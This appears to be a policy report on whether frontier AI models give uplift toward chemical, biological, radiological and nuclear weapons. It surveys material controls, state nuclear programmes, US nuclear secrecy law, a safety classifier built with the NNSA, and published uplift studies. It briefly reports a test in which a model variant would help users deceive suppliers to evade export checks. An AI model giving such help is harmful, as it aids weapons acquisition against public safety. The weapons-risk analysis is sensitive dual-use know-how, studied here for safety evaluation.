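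Controls differ by country, but people in most of the world can use the same models. A developer can't assume that every user faces American rules on DNA or European rules on chemicals, so it should pay more attention to the weakest controls an attacker could realistically exploit than to the average. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign DNA suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Until foreign suppliers adopt screening, strict controls in one country may mainly lead attackers to look elsewhere.

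The most direct challenge is that AI could weaken the material barriers themselves. Export controls and customer checks depend on people recognising a suspicious buyer, and a model that is good at deception might help such a buyer look legitimate. If AI doubled both the chance of getting the material and the chance of having the knowledge, success would become four times as likely, compared with twice as likely if it doubled only the chance of having the knowledge. OpenAI recognises this possibility, since its definition of CBRN risk for regulators includes help with acquiring weapons and materials. SecureBio's test of an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant shows that developers can't assume a model will refuse to help evade such checks.

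Developers don't need nuclear secrets or a chemical laboratory to test whether a model will help users evade controls on materials, because such help involves buying and paperwork more than science. They could also apply the same refusal rule in all four domains with little effect on most scientists, who have no need to deceive a supplier. Exporters and compliance officers would still need answers about how the controls work, so the refusal rule would have to distinguish questions about following a control from requests for help evading it.

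## States as the likely users of nuclear help

Governments would probably gain the most from AI help with nuclear weapons, because almost nobody else can produce fissile material. OpenAI's argument relies on this material being hard to get, so it is reassuring about a lone attacker but not about a government with its own enrichment plant. How much a model could help such a government depends on what else has held weapons programmes back.

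The Belfer Center's *Report of the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security* (2025) warns that a capable terrorist group with enough stolen material might also be able to build a crude nuclear bomb, which could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. But the task force says that basic instructions are already widespread, so a model that only repeated them would add little.

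### What slowed earlier programmes

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more have the industry and scientists to try to build them. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that a country that acquires a technology also needs people who can make it work, factories that can produce the parts and managers who can fit it into a larger programme. The country must do all this while other governments try to stop it.

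Montgomery's main example is A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole plans for uranium-enrichment equipment from Urenco, a European consortium. Pakistan used the plans, and Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they didn't explain the designers' choices. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed their own took two years on average. Those countries attempted less difficult designs, so the comparison exaggerates how much relying on the stolen plans slowed Pakistan. Bad management also slowed Pakistan, since its uranium and plutonium teams competed and hardly anyone supervised Khan.

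Libya had even more trouble using what it bought. Khan said Libya and Iran lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. Libya also may not have wanted a bomb very much, and Montgomery suggests its programme was partly a bargaining chip.

Buying from Khan also exposed the buyers to detection and sabotage. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a shipment of parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had the ship intercepted. Libya gave up its programme that year. Knowledge of the equipment later helped saboteurs damage Iran's enrichment work, in part through the Stuxnet computer virus.

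Iraq was much better at avoiding detection. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that international inspectors largely missed its programme until the Gulf War exposed it in 1991. The inspectors had concentrated on sites that Iraq declared, while Iraq worked at undeclared ones and bought equipment abroad. According to the Belfer Center, Saddam Hussein had responded to an Israeli attack on Iraq's nuclear facilities in the 1980s by committing more to the programme and choosing methods that were harder to detect.

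Yet Iraq had no bomb when the war began. Montgomery notes that regimes built around one ruler seem to seek nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often, because they govern badly. North Korea is an exception. It chose better equipment than Iran and Libya, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Even so, Khan did little to speed up its first nuclear test, in 2006, because that device used plutonium and his network supplied uranium enrichment technology.

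An AI model could have helped with some of these problems. Khan's customers had plans without the reasoning behind them, and a good model might have supplied some of that reasoning. Its advice also wouldn't have involved a shipment that spies could track. But a model couldn't have made Pakistan's rival teams cooperate or given Libya a stronger reason to persist, and all these countries would still have needed to buy or make the equipment.

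### Where analysts expect AI to help

Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists for *Revolution or Evolution*, a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps most where a programme already has skilled people and resources. They expected it to help with simulations, component design, manufacturing and fault-finding, and thought it might also help a programme find suppliers or hide its purchases.

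Countries with competent engineers but no weapons experience are the most likely to benefit from AI help. Established nuclear powers may gain less in weapon design because they have already refined their designs, and countries with no experts may gain little because they couldn't tell good advice from bad. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know how to produce nuclear fuel from start to finish but have not built weapons. Most of them have shown no recent sign of wanting any, so their ability alone is weak evidence of the risk.

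The survey collected experts' opinions before the large improvements in AI during 2026, and it did not measure uplift. It is therefore a better guide to the kinds of help a model might give than to the amount.

Several experts interviewed for NTI (2025) feared that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make secret uranium enrichment easier by spreading hard-won practical knowledge and helping researchers avoid dead ends. If they are right, AI could weaken the barrier that OpenAI relies on. The experts also stressed how hard it is to create and run a nuclear weapons enterprise, which fits the history of Libya and Iraq.

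The Belfer Center's task force likewise concluded that AI and other new technologies could make weapons programmes easier, faster and cheaper. It thought three to five more states could plausibly seek nuclear weapons within a decade. Its reasons were mostly political, such as allies' doubts about American protection and the chance that Saudi Arabia might seek a bomb if Iran got one. AI could therefore matter most when a political crisis has persuaded a government to pursue nuclear weapons.

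States that already have nuclear weapons will use AI too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who discussed using AI to simulate explosions and study how warheads age. They considered such research less risky than involving AI in decisions about launching weapons. The research could still improve an existing arsenal, but it wouldn't add another nuclear-armed state.

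### The race with the inspectors

AI can also help inspectors find secret programmes. Allison and Herzog describe software that searches satellite images for suspicious sites and trade records for unusual purchases. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Results elsewhere have been mixed. In one trial that Montgomery mentions, a system that searched news articles missed known proliferation risks.

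Allison and Herzog model this as a race between technologies that help a country build weapons secretly and those that help others detect the work. They give each side a score, and the gap between the scores determines the chance that a secret programme escapes detection. The expected number of undetected attempts, R, is this chance multiplied by the rate of attempts, summed over ten years. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

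The basic version assumes that a government makes one secret attempt every 20 years on average. In another version, the rate can rise as much as fourfold once hiding becomes much easier than detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| How quickly the technology that helps weapons programmes improves at first | Modest detection upgrades | Large, early detection upgrades | Modest upgrades, with more attempts when hiding is easy | Large, early upgrades, with more attempts when hiding is easy |
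|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the first column, about a third of attempts escape detection at the slowest rate of progress and about four-fifths at the fastest. Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores and several other inputs by judgement, so the percentages are not forecasts. The more useful result is the pattern, in which better detection can keep up with moderate progress but not with very fast progress. If progress is very fast, they recommend controlling the models themselves and reducing governments' reasons for wanting a bomb.

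They expect detection to fall behind because companies improve AI continuously, while governments usually improve detection in jumps after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's programme. Montgomery is more optimistic and expects AI to have a small net effect, because governments tightened export controls and improved monitoring when earlier technologies seemed likely to spread nuclear weapons.

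Allison and Herzog reply that AI is easier to adopt than specialised equipment, since many countries already have people who use it at work. Ease of adoption makes a weapons programme more likely to use AI, but the programme would still have to turn the advice into working machinery. Montgomery's history is the best evidence that this step is hard. It can't show how much a capable adviser would help, because none of the earlier technologies could answer an engineer's questions.

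### Tests that can't register help to a government

OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, and Amazon's concerns non-experts. A novice without fissile material will fail to make a nuclear weapon, however good the model helping them is at nuclear engineering. Uplift measured as an increase in their chance of success is therefore practically zero.

A model could instead help a government finish its programme sooner, with fewer staff or with fewer suspicious purchases. Suppose a secret programme takes 12 years and inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering it each year. It has a 28% chance of finishing undetected. If a model cuts the time to eight years, that chance rises to 43%. A written test designed for novices wouldn't measure this benefit, because the government's scientists could already answer most of the questions.

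The discussion among companies has a similar gap. VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from a nonproliferation institute in Vienna, describes a growing debate about criminals and other malicious actors who want weapons of mass destruction. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that experts found nuclear risks hard to assess without specialist knowledge and classified information. The Forum avoided this problem by concentrating its discussions on the security of nuclear sites and materials. That is a sensible way to study theft by a small group, but it doesn't address governments that make their own nuclear material and so have no need to steal it.

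Anthropic's 2025 threshold for help to moderately resourced states fitted the problem better, but the company dropped nuclear weapons from its thresholds in 2026.

A suitable test would give experienced weapons scientists realistic problems, some with the model and some without, and measure how much time it saved and how many mistakes it prevented. Only a government laboratory could run this test in full, but a company could measure how much its model speeds up civilian nuclear engineers, whose work overlaps with parts of a weapons programme. A large effect would be a good reason to ask the government to examine the model more closely, though it wouldn't prove that the model could help build a bomb.

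### Precautions that suit a government user

Refusals on a public chatbot would do little to stop a state programme. Much of what its engineers need to know concerns ordinary manufacturing and software, so their questions need not mention a weapon. A classifier that blocked them all would also block questions from civilian industry. A secret programme would also have reason to avoid the chatbot, because its questions could reveal its problems to a foreign company. Refusals are more useful against a small group that has stolen material, or against someone inside a programme who uses the chatbot carelessly.

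Protecting the weights matters much more. A government that stole them could run the model on its own computers, without the company's classifiers or monitoring, and could train it further on secret data. Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that capable states would gain most from customised models and from proprietary or classified data. A company that takes this threat seriously has to protect its weights against national intelligence agencies, which is much harder than keeping out ordinary criminals.

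Customer checks could help when a weapons programme needs more access than an ordinary account provides. The AI company would have to find out who owns the customer and what the work is for, since the programme could use a front company. Montgomery recommends similar checks on how buyers use other exported technologies. These checks would affect far fewer people than a strict classifier, because most users never need that much access.

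Export controls could apply to AI models as well as equipment. Exporting countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Allison and Herzog want it to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for weapons work. Montgomery cautions that restricting a technology can draw attention to its military value or encourage countries to develop their own. Controls on an open-weight model would also have to apply before its developer publishes the weights, because anyone can download them afterwards.

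Government tests would help a company decide how much of this protection it needs. If officials found that a model could save a weapons laboratory years of work, the company would have a strong reason to improve its security before training a more capable model, even if the current one had never helped a novice. The company would need only a result clear enough to act on, not the classified details.

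### Governments with other ways to get help

Bajema and Zarka think advanced states could build their own AI systems for weapons work, so these states may not need to steal a model or pose as customers. Protecting one company's weights would then deny such a state only the advantage that company's model has over its own. But several of the countries best able to build a leading model already have nuclear weapons. A country seeking its first bomb may have much less computing power and fewer AI specialists, so protecting the weights could still make a difference.

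Open-weight models weaken this defence, because any government can download and adapt them. Developers should therefore test a model for nuclear ability before publishing its weights, while they can still decide not to. If the best open model is a year behind the best protected one, keeping the protected weights safe delays access to that level of ability by about a year. The delay may be worthwhile, particularly if inspectors use it to improve detection.

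Help to one government can also reach others. Pakistan's technology ended up in Iran, Libya and North Korea, and the Belfer Center's task force notes that North Korea allegedly helped Syria. The task force also expects each additional nuclear state to increase the chance that weapons or material will reach a terrorist group. A developer therefore can't treat help to states and nuclear terrorism as separate problems.

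### State chemical and biological programmes

The same argument applies to chemical and biological weapons, but less strongly. Governments carried out the deadliest chemical attacks on record, and Japan's Unit 731 was far larger than Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. But smaller groups can get the materials for some chemical and biological weapons, so developers need to consider these groups as well as states. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold for more capable attackers already cover some expert work in these domains.

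The experts Bajema and Zarka consulted expected AI to help people with intermediate expertise most. In biology, these are scientists who lack knowledge of weapons, and in chemistry, people who already have some training. The experts also expected AI to help state programmes design new biological agents. They saw less reason for a state to use AI to make traditional chemical weapons, because existing methods work.

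The experts also thought the aims of these programmes were shifting from mass casualties towards assassination, sabotage and keeping regimes in power. A government could use a new poison to kill one dissident without coming near any of the casualty thresholds in laws or company policies. A developer might still want to prevent that, but it would need a reason other than catastrophic risk.

Detection also differs between the domains. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can use AI to look for violations, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Intelligence agencies may detect some violations, but a state can explain a vaccine plant much more easily than a secret enrichment plant. Biology therefore gives a developer worried about state programmes at least as much reason to protect its model weights as nuclear weapons do.

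## Nuclear secrecy law and AI safeguards

Governments everywhere keep their weapons programmes secret, but American law also makes some nuclear information secret even when a private citizen works it out alone. So an AI company can't hire bomb designers to test its model and then publish the score, as it can with virologists. Whether this secrecy is reassuring depends on how much it hinders attackers and how much it hinders people checking that a model is safe.

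### Secret from the moment it exists

Congress set up the nuclear secrecy system in 1946, when it moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of that year continued the rigid controls of the wartime bomb project and named the protected information "Restricted Data". *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which contains the Energy Department's current rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (essentially fissile material), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category.

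Most American secrets are pieces of government information that an official has judged to need protection and classified under an executive order. Restricted Data is secret without any such decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". Zhang and Henderson give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976, using only public information, to show that plutonium needed better protection. The government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute.

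The Energy Department's rules soften this a good deal. The department treats new information that fits the definition as classified until the director of its Office of Classification decides. But the director can't classify the information if there is significant doubt that it needs protection. The director also considers whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help terrorists or other countries, and whether publication would benefit the public. The department presumes that detailed weapon designs should be classified and that general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced should not.

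Basic chemistry, biology and medicine are on the open list too, and no American law makes a finding about a virus or a nerve agent secret from the moment of discovery. Governments classify some of their own research in these fields, but university scientists publish extensively on pathogens and toxins. AI developers can write difficult biological tests from that literature, and their models learn biology from it. Secrecy probably keeps some nuclear details out of the training data, which makes a model less dangerous in the nuclear domain but harder to test.

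The penalty for disclosing Restricted Data depends on the person's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who discloses it to injure the United States or give a foreign country an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who only had reason to believe the disclosure would have either effect faces at most ten years. Under the next section, acquiring the data is a crime only if the person intends one of those effects, so that section wouldn't cover a curious user who got a nuclear secret from a chatbot.

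### How well the secrets have held

In spring 1964, before China's first nuclear test, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether young physicists who had never worked on weapons could design a nuclear bomb using only open literature. One participant called it "truly a do-it-yourself project", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. According to the *Nth Country Experiment* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, an experienced weapons designer told two of the physicists, Dobson and Selden, that their design was comparable to the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

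The experiment resembled the control arm of an uplift study. It measured what trained physicists could do in about three years with a good library, and they managed to design a weapon. An AI model that gave them the same design would mainly have saved them time. It might add more for people without physics training, but the experiment didn't test them. The physicists also stopped at a design, so they never had to obtain fissile material or manufacture the parts, which is where several of A.Q. Khan's customers struggled.

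Livermore could run the experiment because it employed people who could judge the result. The government has released the 1967 summary report only with heavy redactions, although the physicists worked from public sources. The Energy Department's rules also allow classification by compilation, which means that facts that are harmless separately can become secret once someone combines them. Language models routinely combine facts from many sources.

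In 1979 the Energy Department sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing a compilation of this kind, an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and department employees for the article. As Zhang and Henderson recount, the government accepted that the information was in the public domain but saw a danger in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

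In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin described a clash between national security and the constitutional doctrine against prior restraint (banning a publication before it appears). Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction blocking the article. This required a reasonable likelihood that the government would win, irreparable harm if the court did nothing, and a balance of interests in the government's favour, but not proof that the article was dangerous. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Warren feared that a wrong decision against the government might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". His reasoning resembles that of an AI developer who adds safeguards because tests can't rule out a catastrophe.

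The magazine appealed the injunction, but within months other newspapers published the secret and the government gave up. *The Secret That Exploded*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, reports that Morland's article came out that November and that independent experts argued it contained no secret. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the government can ban the publication of nuclear information that a private person has worked out. *Restricted Data*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the case as the only time anyone has tested that power in court.

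Both episodes suggest that secrecy can slow capable people but can't stop them from working out the general design of a weapon. They are much weaker evidence about whether secrecy can protect the details that make a design reliable, because neither Morland nor the physicists had to build anything.

### What a developer can't test alone

A thorough test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge needs difficult questions and someone who knows the correct answers. A company can write its own questions about reactors or the published history of weapons, but it can't lawfully obtain the classified designs needed to grade answers to harder ones. Hiring a weapons designer doesn't solve the problem. Energy Department rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets they see in open literature, because a comment could do more damage than the original publication.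 Telling a company which of its model's answers were right would presumably do the same kind of damage. This difficulty is behind OpenAI's statement that it can't fully study nuclear risk outside a classified setting.

The company may not know whether a model's answer is classified. The Department of Energy's general rule presumes that new weapons information is classified, but another rule allows only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary to classify information that a private party produced without a government contract. They must do so in writing and publish a notice, which need not give details. Depending on how the rules are read, a model's original weapon design becomes secret either as soon as it appears on the screen or only when one of these officials classifies it in writing.

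Such letters are rare. The Federation of American Scientists once described the SILEX uranium-enrichment process as the only privately produced information the government had ever classified this way, but issued a correction after an Energy Department official recalled at least one other case. A procedure that needs one of the department's two most senior officials couldn't handle a large number of chatbot answers, so developers will usually have to guess whether an answer would be classified.

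Zhang and Henderson think a developer could well be liable if its model gave instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if the model had assembled them from public sources. They note that Warren seemed to infer the publisher's "reason to believe" that the article would cause harm from the danger of the information itself. If other courts reasoned the same way, a company's public warnings about nuclear risk could become evidence against it, which would discourage companies from investigating the risk. But Warren's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and knowing that a model might help a weapons programme is different from having reason to believe that a particular answer will.

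The law may treat open-weight models differently. Zhang and Henderson suggest that when a company runs a model behind a filter, only the model's outputs might be born secret, but that published weights might themselves be born secret if anyone can extract a nuclear secret from them. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law, but that helps only if the government learns of the danger before the developer publishes the weights.

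Companies can avoid part of the problem by testing for other abilities. The Frontier Model Forum lists three that might help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear site: piecing together public information to find a site's weaknesses, planning an attack, and deceiving the staff. It hopes to develop tests that use no classified information. Details of site security are often sensitive or classified, so such a test might have to use an invented site. The test could show whether a model makes good plans, but not whether a real site's guards would stop them. The Forum points out that these abilities also matter for other critical infrastructure, so a developer could use the same test to help assess the risk of sabotage at chemical plants, which current chemical thresholds mostly don't cover.

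### A classifier built with the government

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) found a way around some of these limits. The agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, which Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, wrote artificial conversations to test it, and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The company then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

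FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was tested on more than 300 prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These percentages are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 benign ones, a small sample for judging false positives. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to radiological attacks, the classifier could still wrongly flag almost 4% of benign prompts.

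Even a lower error rate could cause many false alarms, because harmful conversations are rare in practice. Suppose that a million conversations touch on nuclear subjects, that 100 of them are harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be harmful.

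When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events, during a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

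The published figures measure how well the classifier detects certain conversations. They don't show how much Claude could help a weapons programme without the classifier, which the NNSA's private tests were meant to measure. They also can't show whether the agency's list covers the ordinary engineering questions a state programme would probably ask. Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, but no other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier.

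The arrangement also depends on good relations with the government, so a company can lose its nuclear tests over a dispute unrelated to nuclear risk. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and given them six months to phase it out. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to allow the technology to be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It had nothing to do with the classifier, but the Energy Department still began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

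The government is gaining other ways to test AI models. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that the three companies agreed in May to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate new models for national security risks before release. Officials were mainly alarmed about hacking at the time, so the agreement does not guarantee thorough nuclear tests. In June NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing system, set up with Amazon Web Services, that can hold Restricted Data up to the Secret level. Such a system could in principle run a model on questions that no company is allowed to see.

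### Whether the law already supplies the precaution

A developer can reasonably argue for doing little about nuclear risk, because governments have kept the most sensitive weapon details out of the open literature and anyone who discloses them risks a long prison sentence. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also subpoena a developer if they suspect its model of revealing nuclear secrets. Biology has no comparable law, so developers arguably have to take more precautions against biological risk themselves.

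But the Atomic Energy Act restricts disclosure and doesn't require anyone to test a model. Anthropic's work with the NNSA was voluntary, and a developer that never asks for a test may never learn that its model is dangerous. Secrecy is also meant to stop people from sharing what they know. It does less to stop a model from deriving the same information, as the Livermore physicists did. Zhang and Henderson want government evaluations to cover AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research.

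The argument from nuclear secrecy law fails almost entirely for radiological weapons, because Restricted Data doesn't cover the radioactive sources used in them. A company can't cite this law as a reason for having no radiological threshold, and secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not testing for radiological risks than for nuclear ones.

American law also covers only part of the world's AI development. Britain's official secrets law applies to government information, and a 2001 anti-terrorism act also makes it an offence to disclose uranium-enrichment technology or information that could endanger nuclear sites. In France, defence secrecy protects information that officials have classified, so a private person's design wouldn't be secret as soon as it was created. However, French law permanently closes public archives that could help someone design or make nuclear, biological, chemical or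 comparable weapons. This rule is closer to a shared standard for such weapons than the American rules are.

Zhang and Henderson argue that the federal law may override state rules on nuclear information, which could weaken a state's protections. They were discussing SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The argument applies less strongly to SB 53, which mainly requires companies to plan for risks and publish their plans. If a court did accept the argument for SB 53, California's shared minimum requirements might no longer cover nuclear weapons.

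Concerns about limited public scrutiny have also arisen recently in cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an executive order that lets the director of the National Security Agency both set a secret standard for AI models' hacking abilities and decide which models meet it. It argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. It recommends that independent, federally funded research centres check the work in secure facilities. The same idea could work for tests of nuclear risk from AI if one weapons laboratory reviewed a test that another had written. The public would still have to trust the government, but would no longer rely on a single institution.

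The government could also publish more without revealing any weapon design. It could report which models the NNSA has tested, whether the testers had versions without safeguards, and whether they found serious uplift. Reporting serious uplift carries some risk, because it would show spies which weights to steal. The NNSA could tell the company first and delay the public report until the company had improved its security.

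Some writers want to extend nuclear-style secrecy. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Extending such secrecy to dangerous biology might keep some methods from attackers, but it would also make biological tests as hard for outsiders to check as nuclear ones are now.

Secrecy is a good reason for a company to leave nuclear testing to the government, but not a good reason to go without a threshold. The company could promise not to release a model more capable than its last one until the NNSA had tested it and found no serious uplift. Outsiders could check whether the company had waited for the result, even if they never saw the test questions. This would require an agency willing to test every such model, including those from smaller companies, and a rule for handling unclear results.

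## What tests and observed misuse show about AI help

Published tests do not show that AI helps most with the deadliest weapons. The broadest comparison so far confirmed that a model helped people with little training plan a radiological attack, but did not confirm such help for chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. Other studies have found that AI helps substantially with written biology tasks and much less with laboratory work. Researchers have tested chemistry far less than biology, and most of the results come from models older than those now on sale.

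### Amazon's study of all four domains

Amazon published the comparison in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, screened those who registered, and ended with 527 usable teams, roughly 120 to 140 in each domain. People in the chemical, biological and radiological groups had taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear group needed no scientific background. The researchers gave the teams an invented attacker, a target and a budget, and asked them to write a plan.

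In each domain, a control group planned for six hours with ordinary internet search, while another group had the model from the start. The remaining teams planned without the model on the first day and spent four hours revising their plans with it on the second. The researchers could therefore measure help with creating a plan separately from help with improving one. In at least one domain, the two measures moved significantly in opposite directions.

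A panel of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan, and another expert stepped in when their scores differed widely. The experts judged how accurate and complete each stage was and how likely it was to succeed.

The team counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its scale and the increase was statistically significant. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that is ten percentage points. The gain also had to appear both in plans written with the model from the start and in plans revised with it. The team used a stricter standard of significance because testing many scores makes it likely that some will look significant by chance.

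These conditions reduce false positives but make false negatives more likely. A real gain of eight points wouldn't count, and neither would a large gain that appeared only in revised plans. In chemistry, the model improved the non-scientific parts of existing plans almost enough to meet the rule, but it didn't improve the science.

| Domain | Material uplift | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery (study's threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (study's threshold) |
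|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

The chemical row shows that expert-level instruction is a poor measure of uplift. Experts often rated the model's chemical instruction as highly as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, yet people who received it didn't write materially better plans than those who searched the internet. The recipients may have been able to find the same information elsewhere, or may not have known how to use the better advice.

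The last two columns give experts' estimates for plans written or revised with the model, so they don't measure the difference the model made. The team set a separate threshold for each domain, based on past plots. Attackers had used a weapon in about 55% of recorded chemical plots but in only 3 of 42 radiological ones, so the radiological threshold for delivery was about an eighth of the chemical one. The radiological plans, at 23%, would have failed the chemical and biological thresholds, and the chemical plans, at 11%, would have passed the radiological one. The finding of material uplift doesn't depend on these thresholds.

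### How far the radiological result goes

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates are judgements about what would have happened. They put the chance of mass casualties from a radiological attack at 21%, which seems high given that 57 radiological events in the historical record killed nobody. The two figures are only partly comparable, because the scenario aimed to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation, which wouldn't necessarily kill them.

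Each domain also had only one scenario. In the biological one, the goal was to cause at least 100 serious infections with an agent that does not normally spread from person to person. Biology's low score is therefore no evidence about how much the model could help someone start a pandemic.

The nuclear scenario differed most. It involved a smuggler with $75,000, ten times the budget in the other domains, who had to obtain fissile material and move it across a border. The participants didn't have to design or build a weapon. The result offers some reassurance about amateur smugglers but none about a government that makes its own material and wants a model's help with engineering.

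The study covered one unreleased model, and Gupta and colleagues describe its radiological result as only slightly above the threshold. They did not yet know why the model had helped, and gave high priority to finding out. Another model or radiological scenario might have produced a different result.

Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. When the team repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that a developer can reduce radiological risk after measuring it. But the second test measured the model with safeguards in place, so the underlying ability may remain.

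### Biological help on paper

Early studies found little evidence that AI helped people plan biological attacks. In a RAND Corporation trial using models from 2023, 15 teams planned attacks, some with a model and some without, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly. Anthropic later gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude 4 models with their safeguards removed. Biodefence experts scored the Claude users' plans much higher and found fewer errors that would have made them fail.

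Gupta and colleagues put the uplift in Anthropic's trial at 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4, with only eight to ten people in each group. Amazon's biological result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Anthropic gave participants much more time, used a different model and did not apply Amazon's significance test. Amazon's larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation for its results, but its participants had six hours, which may be too short to learn how to get the most from a model.

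In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several leading models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The researchers report the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but they still got most questions wrong.

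The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Testing a model by itself can therefore overstate how much it helps an untrained person, who may ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer. It can also understate the help available to someone who learns to use the model well. On one long task, the novices without models did about as well as those with them. Everyone had received the most important paper in advance, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the advantage models usually give novices comes from finding the right source. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

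The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a similar result for written work. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure than those with only the internet. The Institute tested some model-written protocols in a laboratory to check its grading. A beginner who can write a protocol that a trained scientist could follow may still be unable to carry it out.

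### Biological help in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The models had no safety classifiers. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represented part of a virologist's work.

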